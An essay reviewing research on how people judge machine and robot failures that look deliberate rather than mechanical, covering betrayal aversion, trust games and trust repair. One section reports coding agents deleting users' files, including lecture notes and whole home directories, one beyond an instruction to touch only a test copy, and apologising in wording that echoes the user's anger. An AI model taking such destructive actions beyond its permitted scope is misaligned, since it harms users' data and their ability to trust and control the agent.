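A tool can also look purposeful without breaking any rule, if it seems able to do a task but unwilling to try. The psychologist Bernard Weiner found that people judge each other's failures partly by whether the person could have controlled the cause. They tend to feel sorry for a student who studied hard and failed a test, but may be annoyed with one who failed after partying.

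Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, applied this distinction to robots. They showed 63 people seven short videos of a robot failing at a task. In one scenario, the robot was supposed to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half the participants saw the giraffe slip from the robot's hands on the way, which suggested a lack of ability. The others saw the robot grip the giraffe properly and then throw it away.

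On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the apparently unwilling robots higher for agency than the incapable ones (an average of 2.80 compared with 2.12). They also blamed the unwilling robots more (2.04 compared with 1.55) and were more disappointed in them. These scores are low, and 26% of answers about the unwilling robots were "not at all", compared with 44% of those about the incapable ones.

The blame did not lead people to reject the robot. The groups hardly differed in their anger or in their inclination to put the robot away or sell it. Their willingness to let it try again was almost identical, at 3.60 for the unwilling robots and 3.63 for the incapable ones. A failure that looks like a choice can therefore affect what people think of a machine without making them want to get rid of it. However, these participants had only watched videos, and the robot had not damaged anything of theirs.

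People also found the robots that seemed unwilling less predictable. When van der Woerdt and Haselager adjusted for predictability, the difference in perceived agency shrank but remained significant, while the differences in blame and disappointment disappeared. This could mean that surprise, more than apparent unwillingness, led people to blame the robots. But those two differences also disappeared when the researchers adjusted for perceived agency, so it is equally possible that people blamed the robots because they saw them as agents. Participants answered all the questions at the same point, so the data can't show which impression came first.

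### Apologies for deleted files

Coding agents often describe their own failures, so users don't have to infer a purpose from what the agent does. In November 2026, University of Chicago law professor William Baude asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, which he later recovered through Dropbox. The agent told him, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

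This sentence identifies a culprit and a motive, or at least a failing. Carelessness is a lack of effort, which Weiner found people blame. Another user received a very different explanation for a similar loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it and replied, "Sorry, typo". This agent also apologized, but for a slip that anyone can make while trying hard.

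Other deletions can be explained without a culprit. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes one to a "variable collision", which usually means two parts of a program used the same name for different things. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* introduced the story as an example of an agent "going rogue". Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, gives a more mundane cause. The developer had told the agent to change only a test copy, but the agent misread where one folder ended and another began because of a directory junction, a Windows folder that links to another folder.

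The word "carelessness" in Baude's case is not evidence that the agent had taken less care than usual. The agent also wrote "You're right to be angry", which suggests that the user's message shaped the apology, as it did OpenClaw's confession to Yue. An apology also can't show whether any aim lies behind such failures.

None of these reports measured how the wording affected users' trust. A proper test would show people the same deletion with different messages. But even if trust stayed the same, the wording could affect how users try to prevent another loss. A user who thinks the agent was careless may tell it to be more careful next time. Keeping a backup and stopping the agent from writing outside the test folder is much more likely to work, and a user who knows about the directory junction will do both.

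### A fault that benefits the maker

The distinction between mechanical and purposeful-looking errors is harder to apply when a fault earns money for the company that made the tool. Suppose a printer reports that its ink cartridge is empty when a fifth of the ink is left, and the printer's maker also sells the cartridges. The sensor may be inaccurate, or the maker may have set it to give the warning early to sell more ink. The maker may also have discovered an accidental fault and deliberately left it alone because it was profitable.

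Most owners who see a purpose in the printer's error, such as selling ink, would attribute it to the company rather than the printer. People seem to do the same with robots that deceive. *Robot Deception*, by Brewer Gillham, describes research by Rosero and colleagues in which people who considered a robot's deception unjustified often blamed its developers or owners. The printer's error therefore looks purposeful if its owner explains it by the company's aim, even if the owner thinks of the printer as a simple machine. Researchers studying such errors need to ask whose purpose people see, because an owner who suspects the company has reason to distrust its other products too.

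The direction of the errors is some evidence of a purpose, but how strong that evidence is depends on how accidental faults behave. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the maker rigged the sensor, and then the sensor reports ten cartridges in a row as empty too early. If an unrigged sensor is equally likely to be early or late each time, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving ten early warnings in a row. A rigged sensor would give them every time. The odds that the maker rigged it therefore rise from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

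But some innocent faults always go in the same direction, such as a blocked tube that makes every reading too low. If the owner thinks that one innocent sensor in ten has a fault like this, the probability that the maker rigged the sensor falls from 91% to about 9%. Companies also have more reason to find and fix the errors that cost them money, so the remaining faults will tend to favour the maker, even if nobody planned them.

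Correcting the fault may not quickly remove the suspicion. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues had 40 people play a video game against one robot while another robot helped both sides. When the helper favoured one side for the first minute, ratings of its fairness fell from 2.88 to 1.92 out of 5. After a minute of equal help they had risen only to 2.22, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Half of these participants were on the favoured side, so the ratings do not reflect only resentment at losing out.

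The printer's owner can learn more from how the company responds to complaints than from an eleventh early warning. An honest company and a dishonest one could both have sold the same faulty sensor, but the honest one has much more reason to fix it once customers report the problem.

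## Harm by a deliberate act compared with harm by chance

Seeing an agent behind a failure may change how much risk people accept, as well as whom they blame. A simple argument explains why it should:

1. The same loss feels worse when somebody chose it than when it happened by chance.
2. People avoid what they expect to feel worse.
3. They will therefore demand better odds before relying on an agent than before relying on chance.

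This could explain why somebody would prefer frequent mechanical errors to rarer deliberate ones, but only if people think of the extra hurt while they are deciding and nothing else leads them to choose differently. Somebody who would hate to be cheated by a neighbour may still lend him money because refusing would be awkward.

### The same shock, given on purpose

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) tested whether harm hurts more when it is deliberate. Each of their 43 participants met a partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, and then sat alone in a room. The computer sometimes offered two tasks, judging the pitch of tones or rating the discomfort of an electric shock, and the partner next door supposedly chose which one the participant would do. For some participants, the partner chose the shock. For the others, the partner chose the tones, but the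 participants knew that the computer was swapping the choice for the shock without the partner's knowledge.

Everyone therefore got shocks, which the researchers had adjusted beforehand to be very uncomfortable for each person. Participants also saw the partner's choice and the coming task in advance, so the shocks were equally predictable for both groups and only their apparent purpose differed.

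On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the intended shocks at 3.62 on average and the unintended ones at 3.00. The groups had not differed in practice rounds before the partner was involved. People got used to the unintended shocks, rating them lower as the experiment went on, but not to the intended ones. If tool failures work the same way, users might get used to a recurring fault but stay annoyed by a failure that looks like a choice.

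The sample was small, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. The experiment also compares malice with failed kindness, because the partner who caused the unintended shocks had tried to spare the participant, and kindness may itself reduce pain. In *Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015), participants rated shocks that they attributed either to chance or to another player's decision, and another player's altruism made the shocks hurt less. Gray and Wegner did not test a cause that is neither malicious nor kind, such as a worn part, so some of the difference they found may come from the comfort of knowing that the partner meant well.

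People may also expect deliberate harm to happen more often. *Model-based representational similarity analysis of blood-oxygen-level-dependent fMRI captures threat learning* reports a brain-imaging experiment with 26 people, who expected more shocks from a partner's intentional choices than from unintentional ones and remembered receiving more. A user with the same tendency might avoid a tool because they overestimate how often it fails. This differs from the argument above, which concerns people who mind deliberate harm even when they know how likely it is.

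### Asking for better odds from a person

To find out whether people demand better odds from an agent than from chance, researchers have to compare a gamble on a person with an otherwise identical gamble on chance. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) did this with students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. The 833 participants include 145 from an earlier American study.

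In the first version of the game, the first player can either guarantee both players 10 points or let the second player choose between two outcomes. One gives both players 15 points, and the other gives the first player 8 and the second player 22. Each point was worth a dollar in the United States and a comparable amount elsewhere. The second player gains 7 points by being selfish, so letting them decide requires trust.

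In another version, each player's possible payoffs are unchanged, but a lottery decides between the two outcomes. The lottery still pays a second player, so concern about what someone else receives can't explain any difference between the versions. Other participants face a lottery with no second player.

Bohnet and colleagues asked participants for their minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting 15 points at which they would gamble instead of taking the certain 10. Participants wrote this number down before learning the real chance. With a human partner, the real chance was the share of second players in the session who had picked the fair outcome. With the lottery, it was a number in a sealed envelope. The researchers had taken that number from the trust games in the same country, but did not tell participants this. If the real chance was at least as high as the participant's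 number, the gamble went ahead. Otherwise the participant got 10 points.

This procedure gives players a reason to answer honestly. Suppose a player would accept a 50% chance but writes 60% to seem tough. If the real chance turns out to be 55%, the player gets the certain 10 points and misses a gamble they wanted. Writing too low a number can force them into a gamble they didn't want.

Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any chance above 2 in 7 (about 29%), because 15 × 2/7 + 8 × 5/7 = 10. Most people wanted better odds than that from a lottery, and even better odds from a person.

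| Country | Chance required from a person | Chance required from a lottery | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 51% | 43% | 8 |
| China | 58% | 49% | 9 |
| Oman | 72% | 47% | 25 |
| Switzerland | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Turkey | 49% | 33% | 16 |
| United States | 54% | 32% | 22 |
| All six | 55% | 40% | 15 |

The average player accepted a lottery only if it was worth at least 10.80 points on average, but accepted a gamble that depended on another person's choice only if it was worth at least 11.85, about 10% more. Bohnet and colleagues attribute this difference to betrayal aversion, which seems to be distinct from risk aversion. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* measured betrayal aversion in individuals and found no significant relationship between the two.

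The gap was statistically significant in Oman, the United States and Turkey. In Switzerland it was borderline in the simple comparison and clearer after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and gender. It was not significant in Brazil or China, but this is weak evidence that people there don't mind betrayal. The 833 participants include all the second players, and only 339 gave the answers used in the main comparison. China had just 21 people in each group.

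### Putting a size on the cost of betrayal

Bohnet and colleagues also give a small model that lets us work out how bad betrayal must feel to produce such a gap. If the best outcome (15 points) has a value of 1 and the worst (8 points) a value of 0, the certain 10 points have some value *s* in between. A player is indifferent between a lottery and the certain 10 points when the chance of the best outcome equals *s*, so *s* is the minimum acceptable probability for a lottery.

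With a person, the worst outcome also involves betrayal, so its value falls from 0 to −*b*. If *m* is the minimum acceptable probability with a person, the player is indifferent when

*m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × (−*b*) = *s*, which gives *b* = (*m* − *s*)/(1 − *m*).

With the averages for all six countries, *b* = (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.55) = 0.33. Betrayal therefore adds a loss of about a third of the distance between the worst and best outcomes, on top of the lost points. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the United States, 0.16 for Brazil and 0.89 for Oman.

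The formula can also be written in terms of the chance of a bad outcome that people will accept:

1 − *m* = (1 − *s*)/(1 + *b*).

When *b* is one third, people accept only three quarters as much risk from a person as from a lottery, which here means 45% instead of 60%. Bohnet and colleagues give the example of a political leader who would rather face a 1% chance of dying in an accident than a 0.8% chance of being killed by a subordinate. This preference implies that *b* is at least a quarter.

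The two hypothetical mail assistants each wrongly delete a batch of messages once in 500 sessions. Suppose a user feels betrayed by the one that writes "I decided these were not worth keeping", with *b* equal to one third. That user should stay with the Rule 14 assistant until its failure rate rises to about once in 375 sessions. This preference is noticeable but not huge, and it can't explain why somebody would put up with ten times as many mechanical failures of the same size.

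The figure of one third is rough. Nobody answered both questions, so it describes the difference between two groups and may not describe any individual. It is also a net figure, because people may enjoy having their trust honoured. If that pleasure added 0.1 on the same scale, the displeasure of betrayal would have to be about 0.46 to produce the same answers.

### Intention or loss of control

People may dislike handing a decision to somebody whose interests conflict with theirs, whatever that person intends, so the gap might have nothing to do with betrayal. Butler and Miller (2015), in *Social Risk and the Dimensionality of Intentions*, tried to separate these two explanations with 158 students in Milan, who played for the same payoffs in euros.

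They reasoned that somebody fully intends an outcome only if they act, can foresee the result and want it. So they removed some of these conditions. In one version, the second player picked one of 17 covered cells, each hiding the fair or the selfish outcome. This player knew what was at stake but couldn't see what was in the cells. In another, the second player picked a cell without knowing that there was a game. In a third, a randomising device picked the cell.

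| Who or what decided | Average chance required |
|---|---|
| A person who knew the payoffs and chose freely | 54% |
| A person who didn't know there was a game | 50% |
| A randomising device | 47% |
| A person who knew the payoffs but picked blindly | 37% |

People demanded least from the person who picked blindly. A simple dislike of giving up control to another person can't explain this, because it would have led them to demand more in all three human versions than from the device. They demanded 17 percentage points less from the person who picked blindly than from the one who chose freely, a difference far too large to put down to chance. Butler and Miller conclude that intentions matter a great deal.

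The results don't fit this conclusion neatly. A person who didn't know there was a game could not have betrayed anybody, yet players demanded only 4 points less from that person than from one who chose freely, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that intentions matter therefore depends heavily on the player who picked blindly. And a dislike of being betrayed can't explain why people trusted that player more than a random device, since removing the possibility of betrayal should only make a person as acceptable as the device. Butler and Miller suggest that people may feel safe with, or even enjoy, a rival who wants to take their money but has to pick blindly. In follow-up sessions, the difference between the blind player and the unaware one shrank from 13 points to about 4, which could be due to chance.

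Butler and Miller also discuss a contrary result from an experiment by Humphrey and Mondorf, in which people disliked depending on a partner just as much when the partner couldn't intend the outcome as when the partner could. The outcome depended on the partner's guess about whether the player was born in an odd or even year. Butler and Miller object that players may have thought a partner could guess better than chance, which would leave some room for intention.

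### When people trusted strangers more than a lottery

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2012), in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, found the opposite of betrayal aversion. They gave students $5, which they could keep or hand to an anonymous stranger. If a student handed it over, it grew to $20, and the stranger could keep it all or give $10 back. The students also decided whether to bet the $5 on drawing a white ball from an urn, which would pay $10. The researchers told 35 students that the chance of getting $10 was 46% in both cases, and 40 others that it was 80%.

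| Chance of getting $10 | Trusted the stranger | Bet on the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 54.3% | 28.6% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 77.5% |

At a 46% chance of a return, giving away the $5 returned an average of only $4.60, and most students refused to bet on the urn. Nearly twice as many were willing to trust a person at the same odds as were willing to bet on the urn. At 80%, slightly more chose the urn, but the difference was well within chance.

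Fetchenhauer and Dunning accept that being betrayed feels worse than losing a bet. In their view, people also hate to show distrust to a particular person, and this can outweigh the fear of betrayal. Participants in the Bohnet experiment named the terms on which they would trust somebody from a group, which doesn't insult anyone, whereas the students with $5 had to say yes or no to a stranger who was already their partner. In another experiment Fetchenhauer and Dunning report, over 60% of people handed over the money when they already had a partner, but only about 35% did when they would get a partner only if they chose to trust.

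Generosity is another possible explanation. A student who kept the $5 left the stranger with nothing, whereas the cautious choice in the Bohnet game gave both players 10 points. The urn was an imperfect comparison because it paid nothing to anyone else. In a further experiment, though, 57% of people trusted a stranger, while only 25% took a coin flip with similar payoffs for themselves. When the coin flip also gave another person the trust game's payoffs, 28% took it. The chance to benefit somebody therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

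*Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* (Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same result from a larger test, with 841 participants across two laboratory studies. The researchers varied the payoffs and made sure that participants saw the same chances of success in the trust games as in the lotteries. Neither study showed any betrayal aversion, and participants again took more risks on a person than on a lottery.

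These results seriously weaken the claim that people generally demand better odds from an agent than from chance. They are weaker evidence against the claim that betrayal hurts, because a strong wish not to offend can hide a dislike of being cheated. It is uncertain whether people are as polite to machines, but few worry about offending a mail filter when they switch it off.

### Unknown odds

In *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) also question the original measurement, asking whether the gap could come from ambiguity, which means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

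Players in the Bohnet experiment did not know the real chance when they named their minimum. Bohnet and colleagues argued that this shouldn't matter, because a rational player can decide whether a 40% chance would be good enough, then a 41% chance, and so on, regardless of what they expect to find in the envelope.

Li and colleagues reply that many people don't reason this way. Participants have to write down one number before the envelope is opened, and they may see the whole procedure as a single gamble with unknown odds. If they feel differently about unknown odds that come from a stranger than about unknown odds that come from an envelope, their answers can differ even if they don't fear betrayal. Li and colleagues give numerical examples in which this happens.

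*Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* supports part of this criticism. The same people named lower minimums when their prospects were worse, so their answers depend on expectations. That dependence would create a false gap if players expected worse odds from the lottery than from people, perhaps because they suspected the experimenters of being mean. If they expected worse odds from people, it would hide part of a real gap. The minimums alone can't show which odds players expected to be worse.

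In their own experiment, Li and colleagues used a different measurement with 248 students. Participants could win €15 by betting on an uncertain event, and the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that each person liked as much as the bet. One group bet on a mark on a hidden card, another on which of three snacks a partner would choose, and a third on which of three ways of dividing money a partner would choose in a trust game. The snack group is useful because it involves another person's choice but no possible betrayal.

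Each person valued bets on all three events and on each pair of them. If somebody treats unknown odds like known ones, the average value for single events and the average for pairs must add up to 1, whatever that person believes about the partner. A total below 1 shows dislike of the uncertainty. On average, the total was 0.07 below 1 for cards, 0.01 below for snacks, and 0.05 above for the trust game. People disliked uncertainty about the cards more than uncertainty about either kind of human choice, and their dislike did not differ significantly between a partner who might betray them and one who was choosing a snack.

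This is good evidence that people don't dislike uncertainty about others in general. It is weaker evidence about betrayal, because participants could also bet that their partner would be selfish and win €15 if they were right. Losing such a bet isn't much like handing somebody your money and watching them keep it, so the method may miss distress that people feel only when they have trusted someone.

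Li and colleagues did find one effect of possible betrayal. Participants responded less to differences in likelihood when betting on a partner's trustworthiness than when betting on cards or snacks. If people react too little to the odds, they will seem too trusting when success is unlikely and too suspicious when it is likely. Fetchenhauer and Dunning's students fit this pattern when the chance of success was 46%, and their results at 80% fit it weakly.

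### When both sides have the same known odds

Polipciuc (2022) reviews the dispute in *Group identity and betrayal* and reports that many studies asking for minimum probabilities in the original way find betrayal aversion. Most studies that make the odds equal, and tell participants so, find that it plays no significant role. Polipciuc also ran two experiments with students, seven months apart, and found betrayal aversion only in the first.

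One exception that Polipciuc names is an experiment by Aimone and Houser, who kept the chance of betrayal fixed and varied whether players could find out that their partner had betrayed them. Players invested about a third less when they could find out. This suggests that some people avoid learning that they were betrayed, and it fits the idea that a message such as "I decided" could do harm that a plain error report would not.

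Another exception is *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, in which participants saw the odds, between 10% and 90%, before each choice. They took fewer risks when a partner might take half their stake than when they might lose the same amount in an impersonal gamble. Their risk-taking also rose less with better odds when a partner was involved, as Li and colleagues would expect. The researchers had not registered their plans in advance, and reviewers asked for more checks on the quality of the data.

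The argument is weakest where it infers people's choices from their feelings. There is modest evidence that deliberate harm hurts more than harm by chance, but people who know the odds often rely on a stranger at least as readily as on a lottery. The betrayal cost of one third comes from one disputed method, so we shouldn't assume it holds across people and situations.

There is also little evidence about the high odds of success that matter most with tools. A mail assistant that fails once in 500 sessions works 99.8% of the time, while the better odds in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment were only 80%. Polipciuc reports that Engelmann and colleagues found a separate effect of betrayal aversion only when players thought their partners were very likely to be trustworthy, more likely than real partners usually are. Users often expect software to work 99.8% of the time, but few people expect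 99.8% of strangers to treat them fairly. If betrayal aversion appears mainly at very high odds, experiments with strangers could easily miss it at the odds people expect from their tools.

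## Whether machines are judged like people who break trust

People who demand better odds when relying on a person than when entering a lottery won't necessarily treat a machine like the person. A user may feel that a program can't betray them because it has no loyalties. But people also tend to apply social rules to computers without thinking, even when they know computers have no intentions, so they might resent a program's failure as they would a colleague's.

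Even a purely mechanical error may feel something like a betrayal to people who don't take the product for an agent. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes research by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second air bag roughly halved the risk, but only 32.6% of participants chose it. Presumably nobody thought that the air bag wanted to hurt anyone, but people seem to have been put off by the chance that a safety device would cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

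### An adviser with its own interests

Kormylo tested whether an algorithm would provoke betrayal aversion too. 275 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk played an investment game for real money. In each of 40 rounds, they could decide how much to put into a risky asset or leave the decision to an adviser. Some had a human adviser, a business student they met on a video call. Others had an algorithm, shown only as a graphic. The advice was identical because the student submitted whatever the algorithm recommended. Participants knew that people who used the adviser earned more on average.

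After ten rounds, some participants learned that the adviser had a small chance of making an accidental error. Others learned that the adviser's incentives differed from theirs and that it would occasionally over-invest on purpose. The rest received no warning. The table shows how often each group used the adviser in the remaining 30 rounds.

| Adviser | No warning | Accidental error | Deliberate over-investing |
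|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.1% | 45.2% | 29.1% |
| Algorithm | 40.6% | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Use of the human adviser fell by 16 percentage points when the adviser might over-invest deliberately, but did not change when the adviser might do so by accident. People were therefore not just reacting to the chance that the adviser could be wrong. Their caution also seems to have cost them about $2.15 from average earnings of $10.29, although this difference was only marginally significant. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, the journal article on this work, reports the loss as 20%.

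Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm. The warning about deliberate over-investing raised use by an estimated 5.5 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so a fall of up to 8 points is plausible, but not one as large as the human adviser's. Kormylo got similar results from 123 students with a different human adviser. The warning reduced use of the human by 12 points, which was marginally significant, and use of the algorithm rose by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

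Kormylo also suggests that people felt some betrayal aversion towards the algorithm at first and then lost it, because a graph shows a dip in use of the algorithm in the earliest rounds after the warning. The evidence for this is thin, since the warning reduced use by an estimated less than 1 point over the first ten of those rounds.

It is doubtful that participants saw the algorithm as disloyal. In a survey after the game, the warning about deliberate over-investing raised concern about betrayal by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among people with the human adviser, but lowered it by about 0.3 points among people with the algorithm. The reminder in each round mentioned only that the algorithm would "occasionally over-invest" when the market was unclear, which could equally describe a crude setting or a betrayal. The experiment shows that a warning can make a person seem disloyal without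 doing the same to an algorithm, but how people would treat an algorithm that did seem disloyal is still an open question.

Two other features limit the comparison. Participants had met the human adviser, and Kormylo suggests that this contact may have increased both their trust and their fear of betrayal. The game also put only money at risk, whereas the air bags involved a risk of death.

### Machines that copy people and machines that choose

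In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) used a trust game in which the partner was either a person or a machine that was as likely as a person to keep the money. Players trusted the humans less than the machine, even after the researchers accounted for players' attitudes to unknown odds and beliefs about how others would behave. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger towards human partners while players were still deciding, which fits the idea that people anticipate the hurt of betrayal.

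This design keeps the odds the same and changes only whether a person or a machine produces the outcome, so it adds to the evidence for betrayal aversion between people. It is weaker evidence about how people judge tools, because the machine is close to a lottery with the same odds as a person, and players had no reason to think it was choosing to cheat them.

A better test would compare a machine that chooses with one that doesn't. Takagi, Li and colleagues (2024) did this with 284 participants in *Effects of Algorithm Aversion and Betrayal Aversion on Trust in AI*. The partner in their trust game was a person who chose deliberately, a person who decided at random, an AI that decided by algorithm, or an AI that decided at random. Players knew how often the partner returned money and also faced an equivalent lottery. Comparing the two AIs comes closest to comparing a purposeful-looking error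 with a mechanical one, because both partners are machines and the odds are known. Kormylo's two warnings about the algorithm allowed a similar comparison, but those participants heard only that failures would be occasional.

The minimum acceptable probability did not depend on the type of partner or how the partner decided. People accepted worse odds from all four partners than from the lottery, which Takagi and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in cooperation and in algorithms.

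The result is evidence against the idea that people demand better odds from a machine that chooses, but it has a weakness. An AI that decides at random is effectively a lottery, so players who took the description literally had no obvious reason to prefer it to the other lottery. Perhaps players overlooked the word "random" or assumed that any AI would do something sensible. "Decides by algorithm" may also not have sounded like a deliberate choice, since many people think of an algorithm as a fixed rule. In both cases, the two AIs would have seemed more alike than the researchers intended.

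Unlike Delle Foglie and colleagues, Takagi and colleagues also found no difference between people and machines. Their players knew the odds, and experiments with human partners have usually found little betrayal aversion when both sides have the same known odds.

### One explosion with two explanations

A machine's failure looks much more purposeful if the machine gives a reason for it. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had 44 students complete two simulated military missions behind a virtual partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, that was meant to detect explosives. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead of them. The partner later acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger and explained why. In one mission it said that its sensor had been too weak, and in the other that it had advised the quickest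 route because they were losing time.

The table shows how the 22 students with the robot rated it after the explosion and then after the explanation.

| Rating of the robot (out of 5) | Weak sensor | Quickest route |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 2.9 | 2.3, then 2.9 |
| Goodwill | 3.2, then 3.8 | 3.3, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.1 |

Both explanations restored some confidence in the robot's ability. Blaming a weak sensor also restored belief in its goodwill, but describing a deliberate choice damaged that belief further. Ratings of the human soldier followed the same pattern. Students also liked the partner less after it described a choice. The robot's average rating for likability was 3.0 after that explanation, compared with 3.6 after it blamed the sensor.

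This is good evidence that people can judge a machine by its apparent intentions, even when those intentions aren't selfish. The robot had put the mission ahead of the student's safety and gained nothing for itself. However, the explanation about the sensor included "I failed to advise you correctly", which works partly as an apology, and the other explanation had no equivalent. Some students also blamed the sensor instead of the robot, as if the sensor were equipment the robot carried. With only 22 students for each type of partner, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the robot and the human.

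The effect on use is less clear. Students were more willing to take the robot on another mission after the sensor fault than after the choice (3.2 compared with 2.5), but Kox and colleagues found no significant effect of the explanation on this measure.

### Moral failures and failures of skill

*Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (Trivedi, Rezaei Khavas and Robinette, 2022) compares moral failures with performance failures, using an online game in which about 100 people searched for targets alongside a robot. When the robot performed badly, it collected red circles, each of which took 100 points from the team. When it behaved selfishly, it collected pink triangles, each of which also took 100 points from the team but added 100 to an individual score. In each round, players decided whether to include the robot's results in the team's before seeing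 what it had collected.

The harm to the team is equal, so the design can isolate the effect of selfishness. Trivedi and colleagues report that the moral failures had a significant effect on trust in their preliminary results, but they give no figures. Players had found it hard to remember what each coloured shape did, so the researchers planned to repeat the test in a realistic 3D office, with fires and fire extinguishers in place of the shapes.

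Clearer evidence comes from a later experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), in which people worked online with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust and then tried to repair it. Moral failures did more damage to both moral trust in the robot and people's willingness to work with it again. Compensation was the most effective repair and also reduced people's discomfort with the robot.

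In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf likewise found that integrity failures reduced moral trust more, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance. Lower moral ratings are unsurprising, as with the cheating robot in the Battleship videos. The effect on willingness to work with the robot again is more informative because it concerns what people would do next.

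People may also retaliate. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise. The robot presented this as a matter of either competence or integrity, and then either apologised or denied it. People were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot presented it as a matter of integrity and then denied it. A deliberately broken promise seems to provoke people more when the robot denies it, as with a human offender, but this doesn't show that apparent intent alone is enough to provoke retaliation.

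In contrast, the reason for a failure made no clear difference when people decided how much money to lend. In *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues had 44 people lend between $1 and $13 a round to a partner who collected boxes in a virtual maze. The partner was a person or a small humanoid robot. In two of the five rounds, the partner returned too little, for one of three reasons. Some participants saw it run into buildings and miss boxes. Others saw it collect mainly red boxes, which earned money only for the partner. A third group saw it perform well and then send back less than it had promised. The amount returned was the same in all three cases.

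Loans fell over the rounds, and the reason for the failure had no significant effect on them. After the failures, people risked more money with the robot than with the human. Alarcon and colleagues warn that the sample was too small for firm conclusions, with about seven people for each combination of partner and failure. They also note that participants may not have understood why a robot would keep money it couldn't use. People have trouble seeing a failure as selfish if they can't tell what the agent would gain from it.

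### When clumsiness costs more

Some failures that look mechanical reduce trust more than failures that look like decisions. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

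| What the robot did in the first video | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Moved towards the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

People lost the most confidence in the robot that fumbled and the least in the robots that smoothly carried out the wrong plan. One participant reasoned that a robot that could put a stapler in the trash was at least capable of the movement. A fumble gives people reason to doubt that basic ability.

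The evidence is fairly weak. The difference between the five failures was no longer significant at the usual level after the researchers corrected for running several tests. With the thermos, 42% of people thought the robot had succeeded, so they saw no failure to forgive. The participants also didn't own the stapler and only had to predict whether the robot would move the bottle next time. An owner who lost belongings to a confident robot might well prefer one that dropped things.

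A wrong plan does not necessarily look purposeful, either. A robot that confuses a thermos with a bottle may have poor vision. Some participants did interpret the marker as disobedience, and the wrong plan reduced confidence in the robot the most. But the robot had also put the wrong object in the wrong place, which may explain the larger drop without any suspicion about its motives.

People may also be more patient with machines that resemble humans. Alarcon and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people guessed the next number in a pattern and then received a suggestion from a computer, an avatar or a human. As the suggestions became less reliable, trust fell less for the more human-like advisers. In two follow-up experiments, the effect depended on the context and how the researchers measured trust.

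If resembling an agent made errors harder to forgive, the avatar should have lost trust faster than the computer. One explanation for why it did not, which Kox and colleagues discuss, is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes, so a machine's error disappoints them more. This also fits algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make an error. But more recent studies have not always found higher expectations of machines, and Kox and colleagues found no difference between their two partners.

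These findings are compatible with a dislike of deliberate harm, because a wrong guess about a number is an honest mistake. People may be more lenient with a human-like machine over errors of skill and less lenient over disloyalty. Alarcon and colleagues found a hint of this pattern in ratings of integrity, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Participants rated the robot lower than the human after poor performance, and the human lower than the robot after a broken promise.

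### Judging by outcome or by intention

César Hidalgo found a similar contrast in people's moral judgements. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, he describes dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged events presented as the action of either a human or a machine. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a tsunami warning system fails to alert a coastal town. Hidalgo's team then modelled how morally wrong an action seemed, based on how harmful and intentional people thought it was.

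In Hidalgo's summary, people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. The perceived wrongness of a machine's action rose almost entirely with the harm it did, while for humans it rose with harm multiplied by intention, so a harmful act seemed much worse if the person had meant it.

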